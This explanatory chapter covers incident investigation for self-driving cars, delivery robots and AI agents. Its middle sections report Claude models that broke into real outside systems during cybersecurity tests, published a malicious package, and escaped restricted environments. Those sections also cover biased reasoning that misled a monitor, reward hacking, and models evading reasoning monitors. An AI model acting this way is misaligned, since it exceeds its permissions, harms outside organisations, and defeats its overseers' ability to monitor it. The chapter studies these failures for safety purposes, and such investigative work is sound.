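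*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) analyses a crash recording without changing anything in the scene. The software goes through the recording in steps of 0.08 seconds and compares the car's predictions with what the other road users then did. It checks whether the car classed the other vehicle as unimportant, predicted the wrong path for it, made an unsafe decision, planned an unsafe speed, or failed to follow its own plan. In one recording, the car overtook a vehicle at a junction because it had not correctly predicted where a second vehicle would go. By the time its prediction was right, the second vehicle was less than 14 metres away, or about 1.3 seconds at the car's speed of 39 km/h.

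ACAV found causes in 103 of 110 recordings of simulated crashes, and the other seven were light scrapes. Sun and colleagues then planted faults in the driving program, which gave them a rare chance to check ACAV's findings against known causes. In 1,206 further crashes, ACAV correctly identified 96% of those caused by prediction faults and 86% of those caused by planning faults. It did worse when one fault set off several problems at once.

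Two details limit what an investigator can learn from this. ACAV listed "vehicle out of control" as a cause in all 103 crashes because they all happened in rain or snow, so the label doesn't distinguish one crash from another. Sun and colleagues also left out recordings in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, noting that the rear driver usually bears more responsibility. A safety investigator would especially want those crashes in the roundabout case, where the car in front did something that nobody behind it could expect.

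ACAV can show that a prediction was wrong, but without a replay it cannot show that a correct prediction would have prevented the crash. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) tests a learned route planner by removing each object in turn from a simulated scene and measuring how the driving changes. The paper uses that change as its standard for which objects mattered, and challenges the shortcut of inferring this from the model's "attention", the weight the model gives each object internally.

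### Rerunning an AI agent

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so the same transcript can continue in different ways. Investigators can use this by *resampling*, which means running the model again from a chosen point in a transcript, often with one thing changed, and counting how often it acts the same way.

Take the agent that paid a forged invoice containing an instruction in white text. Suppose investigators rerun it 100 times from just before the payment, and it pays 80 times. They delete the white text, rerun it another 100 times, and it pays 10 times. The estimated effect of the white text is

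0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70

The standard error of that difference is √(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.1 × 0.9/100) = 0.05, so the true effect is probably between 60 and 80 percentage points. With only ten reruns of each kind, the range would be roughly 40 to 100.

The unedited reruns are necessary because some failures disappear when the agent is simply run again. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a collection of agent failures in which plain reruns repaired 6.9%. An investigator who makes one edit and sees one successful rerun may have found the cause, but the rerun might also have succeeded without the edit.

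According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), someone who labels a finished transcript cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. The paper cites a study of 150 runs in which failures to verify results were also frequent in successful runs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) turns resampling into a routine procedure and includes a way to divide responsibility among steps that matter only in combination, as Uber's braking rules did. So far, the procedure has been validated on artificial cases in which the right answer is known.

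### Four break-ins and the first explanation

On 9 September 2026 Anthropic published an unusually detailed investigation of four incidents in which Claude models entered outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The investigation used resampling and three other methods. In each test the model had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional target's computer. The instructions set no limits on where it could look and stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. An outside partner, Irregular, built all four tests.

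| Model | What it did | How it described the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its target unreachable, tried to quit and could not, then entered an outsider's computer | Part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Real, but included in the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used one system's leaked credentials | A simulation |
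| An internal research model | Lost its target when the test shut it down, then entered a neighbouring system | A replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |

Anthropic first described three of these incidents on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around the model. Anthropic said the models had attacked real systems because they believed, arguably with reason, that the systems were simulated. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself.

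In September Anthropic withdrew much of this, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on the basis of Claude's statements alone. It now attributed the behaviour to *biased reasoning*, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Investigators of an AI agent can read the reasoning it writes between its actions, which a car does not provide. Mythos 5's reasoning treated new evidence as part of a simulation 72% of the time and did not address whether it was real 27% of the time. It clearly treated the evidence as real in three cases, about 1%. Early on, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then concluded that the internet was probably fake, partly because, according to the July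 account, the computers' clocks showed 2026.

Read from start to finish, the transcript is a coherent story of an honest mistake, and it can mislead software too. When Anthropic gave it to an automated monitor, the monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When staff removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. The opposite happened with the internal research model, where the monitor would have caught the incident only because the model wrote about the harm it had done. An investigator should therefore read the actions without the reasoning first, then read both, and look most closely at where the two readings differ.

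Training can also make written reasoning less informative. If a developer penalises a model for writing about shortcuts, the model may learn to leave them out of its reasoning but keep taking them. Someone who read only the reasoning would then wrongly think the model had improved. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, reports that one recent Google model's reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often get past monitoring of that reasoning when it has a motive to, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks. Before relying on a transcript, an investigator should ask the developer whether any part of training rewarded or penalised the content of the model's written reasoning.

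### Questioning the model

Investigators can cut a transcript short, insert a question as if a person had interrupted, and sample the model's answer many times. Anthropic used this method to ask Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after the model had settled on publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250 of about 1,880, and was near zero for long stretches later, although the model had meanwhile seen more evidence that the internet was real.

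The answers also depended on how the question was worded. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when told that its reply was a private note. When it admitted possible harm and was then asked why it was continuing, it took the admission back 56% of the time and stopped or scaled down its actions 7% of the time.

A questioner can easily get a confession from a model such as Opus 4.7. When asked whether it had permission to access the company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. It answered every time that it had no such permission when asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's live system. The wording of the second question strongly suggests that answer. The model also replies by writing a new explanation of the transcript rather than recalling what it did, and this explanation may have little to do with what caused the original act.

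A better use of questions is to test what a model can recognise. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to be real, compared with about 1% during the incident.

That gap may arise partly because nobody asked Mythos 5 during the incident whether the evidence was real, and it often didn't consider the question. But even excluding those cases, it called less than 2% of the evidence real. More importantly, the copies saw each item without the rest of the transcript, so they did not see the false statement that there was no internet access. A person whose employer had told her the same thing would also read the evidence differently. The comparison therefore shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the signs and that something in its context stopped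 it from doing so, but not how much was due to the model's bias and how much to the false instruction. The research model had received the same false instruction and called 31% of its evidence real, against 66% when copies saw the items separately. Anthropic warns that comparing the two models is not quite fair, since the research model's figures cover a period when it was actively investigating the question.

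### Editing the transcript

Resampling let the investigators test the July explanation directly. If the models attacked because they thought the targets were fake, evidence that the targets were real should have deterred them.

| Model and point in the transcript | Edit | How often it went ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | None | About 45% |
| | Technical signs that the network is real | About 45% |
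| | A plain statement that the computer is live on the public internet | 0% |
| Opus 4.7, facing the real company's website | None | 69% |
| | A record of a long-established business | 67% |
| | A notice on the website forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Research model, having seen a real company's name | None | 94.5% |
| | Details changed to look fake | 100% |
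| | A neutral sentence at the start of its reasoning | 86% |
| | A sentence saying the target is real, in the same place | 0% |

The technical signs raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead just as often. The July explanation cannot account for this. Part of the explanation still holds, because the plain statement stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route, although in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Opus 4.7 responded strongly to evidence that access was forbidden, while evidence that the company was real had no effect.

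Anthropic was reassured in July when the research model stopped, but reruns removed that reassurance. When investigators restarted the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so what looked like good judgement in a single transcript was a rare outcome. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the model would still have stopped within a hundred actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.43). If the chances are closely linked, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

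The neutral sentence is a useful control because it contained no information about whether the target was real. The stopping rate still rose from 5.5% to 14%. Some of the effect of any edit may therefore come from the interruption itself, so investigators should always include an edit that they expect to have no effect.

Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last item in Mythos 5's context, the model stopped at once in 90% of reruns. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, 45% with two turns, and 40% with three. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues mainly because it has been continuing. The figures fit that explanation, but they would also fit a model that gives more weight to the most recent text. Putting three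 turns of unrelated material after the reminder would help distinguish the two explanations.

Resampling has limits. In the longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the outside world, perhaps badly. The earlier misconduct stays in the transcript, so the model may partly be following its own example. Language models also graded most of the results. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, and its own figures support this. From the same starting point, Mythos 5 went ahead in about 45% of reruns on one measure and about 77% on another.

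A controlled rerun deserves more weight as evidence of what caused an act than anything the model wrote about itself. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The point about experience is fair, but those two methods had supported the July account.

### Looking at the activations

A model's *activations* are long lists of numbers that hold the intermediate results of its calculations. Anthropic used two tools to interpret them. A *natural language autoencoder* is a model trained to describe activations in ordinary sentences. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the ones that usually come before a given word.

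Mythos 5's reasoning for 234 actions described its environment as simulated. For 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's description included something like "this is real", although the written reasoning expressed no doubt that the environment was simulated. The T-lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% of positions in comparable text.

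This could mean that the model had doubts it did not write down. But the autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and the T-lens gives only single words. Interpreting the 19% requires knowing how often the autoencoder outputs "this is real" for a run that truly is simulated. If it does so 15% of the time, the 19% is almost no evidence of unwritten doubts. The T-lens result does have a comparison, in which the signal was only 1.4 times as common as in the ordinary text.

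In other descriptions, the model was "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing at that moment, so the tool may only have described the text. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive by themselves and weakly suggestive alongside the other evidence. At present, activations can give an investigator a reason to run another experiment, but they are too uncertain to establish a finding by themselves.

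### Whether the behaviour is a general tendency

A single incident shows only what a model did on one occasion. To find out what the model is disposed to do, investigators have to examine how it behaves in other situations and how other models behave in the same situation.

Anthropic gave the transcripts to other models at the moments just before the harmful actions. At Mythos 5's decision point, Claude Opus 5 declined to go ahead every time and Claude Mythos 5.1 declined about 85% of the time, compared with 23% for Mythos 5. The trigger was identical, so the difference must lie in the models. But Opus 5 almost never declined on the research model's transcript. The other models also hadn't written the earlier steps, which may have made it easier for them to object.

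The company then built new simulated tests. In one, the only solution lay outside the permitted systems, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In ordinary programming tasks unrelated to security, Mythos 5 tried to escape its restricted environment in about 60% of runs. This suggests a disposition that extends beyond hacking exercises.

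Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its released models across these tests, but its chart for the programming tasks shows 70% for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The absolute rates are also uncertain because the software running the tests was designed to provoke bad behaviour. The tests were simulations, so model outputs that identified them as such were correct.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* differs from Anthropic in interpreting the evidence as a problem in the supply chain for tests, since one partner built all four. The counterfactual test supports that reading, because a closed network would have prevented every incident. It equally supports Anthropic's reading, because a model that stopped when the signs pointed to a real target would have prevented harm even with the network open. The network is much easier to fix, but the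 model would still be disposed to continue despite such signs, and it might encounter another open network.

### Searching the training for a cause

Investigators could in principle answer the training question as they answer the others, by changing one thing and running it again, and with a small enough system they can do so. *D'BEAST* (2026) replays the complete training record of a small driving agent with and without its bad experiences. The agent trained on the full record reached its goal from 33 of 40 starting points, and the one trained without the bad experiences reached it from none. This result is clear, though it concerns a whole category of experience. The study also traced single decisions to small groups of experiences, but it had only nine cases to check, and the agent trained on the full record succeeded in three of them.

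Nobody can afford to retrain a large language model hundreds of times, so Anthropic had to rely mostly on indirect evidence. It examined *reinforcement learning*, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. Mild biased reasoning fell from 3.4% of Mythos 5's attempts early in this stage to 2.0% late in it. If training had been rewarding such reasoning, the rate would probably have risen. But these cases were much milder than the incident, and it is unclear how closely they are related to it. In the largest group, about 42% of the cases, the model argued along the lines of "the tests won't check this".

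One clue fits the incident better. In about 0.025% of attempts, Mythos 5 justified a reckless or dishonest act by saying its surroundings were simulated. Most of these attempts were at computer-use tasks in which a flaw made the intended solution impossible. The surroundings were indeed simulated, as they are in many training tasks, so the model may have learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure.

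Anthropic also now thinks that leaving out one set of training exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the behaviour. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included early exercises in which the task was impossible and training rewarded the model only for accepting that. The company suspected that these exercises made the model lazy, and its staff found the version without them more usable, so it released that version.

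To test this, researchers resumed training from a midway point with a wider set of such exercises. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, the model averaged about 5.2 at the midway point, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version with more exercises about 2.8. This is good evidence that the exercises reduce biased reasoning, but much weaker evidence about where that reasoning came from, because a remedy can work even if its absence didn't cause the problem. Several older models also scored worse than Mythos 5 on this scale, so biased reasoning alone cannot explain why Mythos 5 behaved so badly in the other tests.

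Another experiment started from a suspected cause. Anthropic had deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged *reward hacking*, which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. In a simplified simulation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, this version attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight released models did. Reward hacking can therefore produce this kind of behaviour, but that does not prove it did so in Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that it could not identify a single root cause. There may not be one, because a training run combines so many influences.

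### How many incidents the search missed

The July account was based on a search of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents within a day or so. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Those runs contained the fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude read. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

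Finding all four known incidents is weak evidence that the search catches most incidents. If a search catches each incident with probability q, it finds all four with probability q⁴, which equals 0.05 when q is about 0.47. So the result cannot rule out, at the usual 95% level, a search that misses half of all such incidents. The evidence is weaker still because the people who designed the search already knew about the four. Biased reasoning had misled one Claude-based monitor, so it could also have misled the Claude model that read the transcripts. Anthropic could measure how often the search misses incidents by hiding a few dozen invented ones among the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

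Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misconduct this severe. They had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. The company has since added one, along with tests of biased reasoning, but expects that other gaps remain.

METR is investigating all four incidents independently. Its agreement gives it transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. The agreement's first term was eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. By early December, METR had published no findings on the incidents. Its November report on the pace of Anthropic's research was a separate project, according to The Indian Express.

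In July, Anthropic said it was discussing a review in which METR could also run the models involved. METR could not do that with the main model in its OpenAI investigation. With that access, METR could repeat the edited reruns, add the missing controls, and have another company's model grade the results. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can at least check how Anthropic interpreted the reasoning in it.

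## Turning findings into changes and checking that they work

Suppose the investigators trace the delivery robot's near miss to the remote operator's override. She had used it to send the robot past a plastic bag and had not seen the van. The finding alone makes nobody safer, because all forty robots still have the same override.

### What a usable recommendation contains

A *safety recommendation* is a change that an investigator or reviewer asks a named body to make. If the investigators write "improve operator awareness", the company can send its operators a memo and call the matter closed. They would do better with something like this:

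> By 1 March, the robot company will change the override so that it cancels the stop for one named object and leaves the response to moving vehicles switched on. The company will demonstrate this in 200 track trials with a van approaching from the side, and will publish its reply to this recommendation within 30 days.

The recommendation should go to the company because it controls the software. Anyone watching the trials can tell whether the change works by seeing whether the robot waits for the van. With a deadline, the council knows when to start asking questions, and publishing the company's reply lets people see if it refuses.

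The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* describes a change made after a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, in September 2022, killing all ten people aboard. Part of the plane's pitch control had come apart because it had no lock ring. In response to the NTSB, the manufacturer told mechanics to fit a new ring every time they took the part apart, instead of judging whether the old one was still good. An inspector can check that a ring is new much more easily than check whether a mechanic judged an old one correctly.

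Investigators can recommend the wrong remedy, so they should also state the hazard. According to the NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, recipients may propose a different change that achieves the same objective. They can also persuade the board that its recommendation would not work or would create new problems.

Investigators shouldn't wait for the final report to issue an urgent recommendation. On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB issued two urgent recommendations about the airspace on 7 March, and the transport secretary acted on them immediately, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The investigation ended about ten months later.

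### How many recommendations lead to action

The NTSB asks for a reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent, and then for an update at least once a year. Its public database gives each recommendation a status. The NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines more than a dozen, of which these matter most:

| Status | What it means |
| --- | --- |
| Open, await response | The recipient has not yet replied |
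| Open, acceptable response | The recipient plans a change that would satisfy the board |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the board wants it to think again |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient has made the change |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient still disagrees, and the board sees no point in arguing further |
| Closed, superseded | A newer recommendation covers the same ground |

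Recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations the board has closed since 1967, a high share given that the board cannot order anyone to act. In 2025 the board closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable. Its website lists 67 and 9 for the same year, but about nine in ten were acceptable by either count.

These percentages leave out recommendations that are still open, and closing one usually takes several years. For example, the board closed five recommendations to NHTSA in 2025, all as acceptable, but at the end of the year another 62 were open with responses the board considered unacceptable. The transport department's agencies and the Coast Guard together had 197 such open recommendations.

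The FAA's record also looks worse in InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air*, which examined about 1,400 recommendations that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had made to the agency since 2000. For nearly a quarter of them, the board had either closed the recommendation after judging the FAA's response unacceptable or replaced it after another crash. The Air Current reports that the NTSB has pressed the FAA since 2008 to require ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the board again asked the FAA to require it on such flights. The FAA agreed that the equipment improves safety but focused on voluntary adoption.

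The NTSB made 50 recommendations after the Washington collision. In July 2026, six months after making them, it said that the country was no closer to addressing many of the serious gaps behind the collision, though it credited Congress with significant steps.

The robots' council could run a similar system with a public spreadsheet. It should count overdue and refused recommendations separately for each recipient, because an average over closed recommendations leaves them out. It also needs a column for whether each change worked, because the NTSB's "Acceptable action" status means only that the recipient made the change.

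### Updating the safety case

The robot company's safety case included a side claim that the robot could enter the road only through its own crossing software. The near miss is a rebutting defeater because it shows the claim is false. The company should mark the claim as defeated, with the date and software version, and do the same for the top claim that depended on it. It should keep the old wording so that later reviewers can see what people once believed and why.

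Other parts of the safety case may still hold. If the logs record that the sensors detected the van in good time, the sensor claim is intact. But the evidence for the side claim was the company's hazard analysis, which missed the override, so every other claim that relies on that analysis now has an undercutting defeater, even if nothing has gone wrong there yet.

Next, the company should look for the same weakness elsewhere, which is easier if the fault is described in general terms. Here, a person's command switched off a protection because the designers expected that person to provide it instead. The robot may have other commands like that, such as a maintenance mode or an order to return to the depot when the battery is low, and an engineer who searches only for faults in the override will miss them.

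The company then needs new evidence for the revised claim. Passing the old tests again provides almost none, because the robot passed them while it had the fault. The new tests have to include the situation that caused the near miss, and the original software should fail them. If it passes, the tests don't reproduce the problem.

Someone also has to decide whether the robots may operate in the meantime. A reasonable rule is to continue only under a restriction that blocks the known route to harm and does not rely on whatever has just failed. Disabling the override meets this rule, but asking operators to be more careful does not. With the override disabled, a robot that stops for a bag will block the pavement until an employee comes to move it. If the investigators don't yet know the cause, the company can't tell which restriction would be enough, and the robots should stay off the roads.

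### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop sign is extended, because children may be about to cross. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an evaluation after a press report that a Waymo car had driven around such a bus in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* lists only that incident, but the agency thought others were likely because the cars were covering about two million miles a week.

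*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The release didn't change the older feature, so a review of only the changed code could easily have missed the problem.

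| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 22 September 2025 | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then drives on, the first event that Waymo later ties to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its evaluation |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a software fix on all affected cars |
| 20 November | The Austin school district demands that Waymo stop driving during school travel hours |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles, which already have the fix |
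| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus in Austin after a remote assistant gives it a wrong answer |
| 23 January | The NTSB opens an investigation |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

The fault Waymo described accounts for only some of the recorded violations. Waymo tied 12 citations to it, the last on 14 November. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, mentions 19 violations in Austin alone by 24 November, though some of those may not have led to citations. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of these came before the August release, they must have had another cause.

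School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports five violations in Austin after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo said that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence about whether the fix worked, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests with two cars, and two or three more violations occurred after that.

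### The remote assistant who answered "No"

The best-documented violation occurred on 12 January. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video. The bus was loading children on a clear morning, on a road with two lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human-driven cars then passed the bus.

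The Waymo car sent a query to a remote assistant about whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. While the car waited for an answer, a fourth human driver passed the bus. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. A fifth human driver followed it, and nobody was hurt.

The software fix may well have worked that morning, since the car stopped and stayed there until a person gave it wrong information. The recall report mentions no change to remote assistance, so even a perfect repair of the fault it describes would not have stopped a person from misinforming the car. The delivery robot's override created much the same problem.

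The NTSB has not yet said why the assistant answered wrongly. A slow connection is unlikely to be the reason, because Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) reports a median delay of about 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres. The assistant may have had a poor picture, too little time or inadequate training, and each would call for a different recommendation. Because a wrong "No" could kill a child and a wrong "Yes" only delays the passenger by a minute, Waymo could require a second person to confirm every "No", which would help in all three cases.

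### Waymo's replies

Waymo told CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and that none of the violations involved a collision. It also said it was confident of doing better around school buses than human drivers (CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). That comparison should be taken seriously, because five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January had human drivers, and cameras on Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year.

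Waymo had 24 violations in Austin by mid-January, about halfway through the school year. By then the cameras would have recorded roughly 3,500 passes in all, so Waymo's cars accounted for about 0.7% of them. The claim that they did better than human drivers is therefore true in Austin only if they made up more than about 0.7% of the vehicles that met stopped buses. That share would settle the question, but Waymo did not include it in its statement.

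The district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its fixes sufficient. A halt would also have carried some risk, because some passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally.

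But once violations continued after 17 November, Waymo had good reason to doubt that it had found every cause. It could also have restricted service without halting it, for example by avoiding streets with school bus stops at pickup times. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* raises the option of putting safety drivers back in the cars. Waymo has accepted interim measures for other hazards. It stopped using freeways because of construction sites, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the whole fleet received an "interim remedy" for the problem of cars slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes.

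### What NHTSA's query does and does not establish

NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

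Both statements can be true, and the fix may still have helped. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the two months before the fix and 15 in the nine months of school after it. Most incidents would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to about 1.7. The actual rate could have risen or fallen. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA's filing marks the totals as confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation.

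Waymo's eight months without a citation include the summer holidays, and a car can break the law without being cited. The record is still some evidence in Austin, because all 519 of the district's buses have cameras, and a district without them would miss most violations. The NTSB is also examining a Waymo vehicle's passing of a school bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. Its full investigation was still open in November, and the board had originally expected it to take 12 to 14 months.

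### How many clean encounters show that a fix works

Suppose that before a fix, a car illegally passed the bus once in every 1,000 encounters (an illustrative rate, not Waymo's). If the fix did nothing, the chance of n encounters in a row without a violation would be 0.999ⁿ. That falls to 5% when n is about 3,000, which matches the rule of three. So after about 3,000 encounters without a violation, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is now lower than 1 in 1,000.

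The test cannot show how much lower the rate is. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 encounters without a violation. A good fix can also fail the test by chance. If a fix cut the rate to 1 in 10,000, there would still be about a 26% chance of at least one violation in 3,000 encounters. A longer test that allows one or two violations is less likely to reject a good fix.

| Violations allowed | Encounters needed | Chance that a tenfold improvement passes |
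| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97% |

The company has to choose a row before it starts counting. If it plans for 3,000 encounters, sees a violation at encounter 2,500 and then continues to 4,700, it gets a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence no longer holds.

The old rate is also uncertain. If it comes from 12 violations in 12,000 encounters, the true rate could plausibly have been as low as 1 in 1,900, and showing that the new rate is lower than that would take about 5,800 encounters without a violation.

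Small tests are unlikely to reveal a fault this rare. If the four hours in the Austin car park allowed 240 passes of a bus, a car that failed once in 1,000 passes would have had a 79% chance of completing them all without a failure. A small test can still catch a gross error, or let engineers try an arrangement that rarely occurs on the street.

The encounters also have to exercise the part that failed. If a car consults a remote assistant in one encounter out of 50, 3,000 encounters include only 60 consultations. Even if the assistants make no errors in those 60, the result shows only that their error rate is probably below 5%. Waymo could test the assistants much faster by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into their ordinary work.

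Another software update may restart the count, because the 3,000 encounters are evidence about the version that drove them. In Waymo's August release, for example, a change to one function altered how the cars behaved around school buses. The company can still use some of the earlier evidence if it runs the recorded encounters through the new version and confirms that it makes the same decision each time. But the bus and other drivers in a recording can't react if the new version does something different.

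Waymo could start again easily, because at thousands of encounters a week it would take only a week or two of term time to repeat a count of 3,000. If it has had no violations since March, it probably already has much stronger evidence than this test requires, and publishing the number of encounters would let others check. A company with a dozen cars might never finish a count between updates, and would have to update less often or rely more on simulation.

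### Learning from other companies' incidents

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no good way to pass the warning to TWA's.

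The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, partly because of that crash. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send it confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. NASA runs it and the FAA pays for it, so the agency that reads the reports has no power to punish anyone. NASA's analysts can phone the person who filed a report to ask what happened. They remove names and other identifying details before adding the report to a public database, and they send out alerts about urgent hazards.

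To encourage reporting, the FAA generally does not fine a pilot or suspend her licence for an unintentional violation that she reports within ten days, even if it learns of the violation in another way. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, they can't be used to measure how often something happens, but the narratives often explain why.

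Public databases of AI incidents contain many entries but few explanations of why the incidents happened. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, and the OECD's AI incidents monitor both rely mainly on news coverage. Journalists can usually establish what a system did and whom it hurt, but they rarely see its logs.

A public register of incidents can preserve little detail about a case. In the Machine Record, which covers robot incidents, the entry on the Waymo query rates the case "no harm" and links to three press articles. It dates the incident to 6 November 2026, which is the day NHTSA opened its query, and no car is known to have passed a bus that day. An engineer at another robotaxi company would learn from the entry that Waymo had a problem with school buses, but would learn nothing about the feature for priority vehicles or the remote assistant.

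The details of this case are public only because Waymo had to file a recall report and the NTSB chose to investigate. No comparable body routinely investigates AI agents, and existing reporting duties cover few of their failures. SAFE, a proposal from August 2026, sets deadlines for reporting AI incidents but gives companies no legal protection when they report. Deadlines can get warnings out sooner, but a company that expects a lawsuit will probably submit as short an account as it can and leave out the explanation that other developers need.

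A shared report could be useful without revealing trade secrets or customers' names. It should describe what triggered the event, which safeguard should have prevented it, why earlier tests missed the problem, what the company changed, and how many similar encounters the system has since handled correctly. For the January violation in Austin, one sentence could cover the first two items: the car stopped correctly for a school bus, then drove past it because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. Any company with remote operators, even one with only forty delivery robots, could check its own system for that fault the afternoon it received the report.
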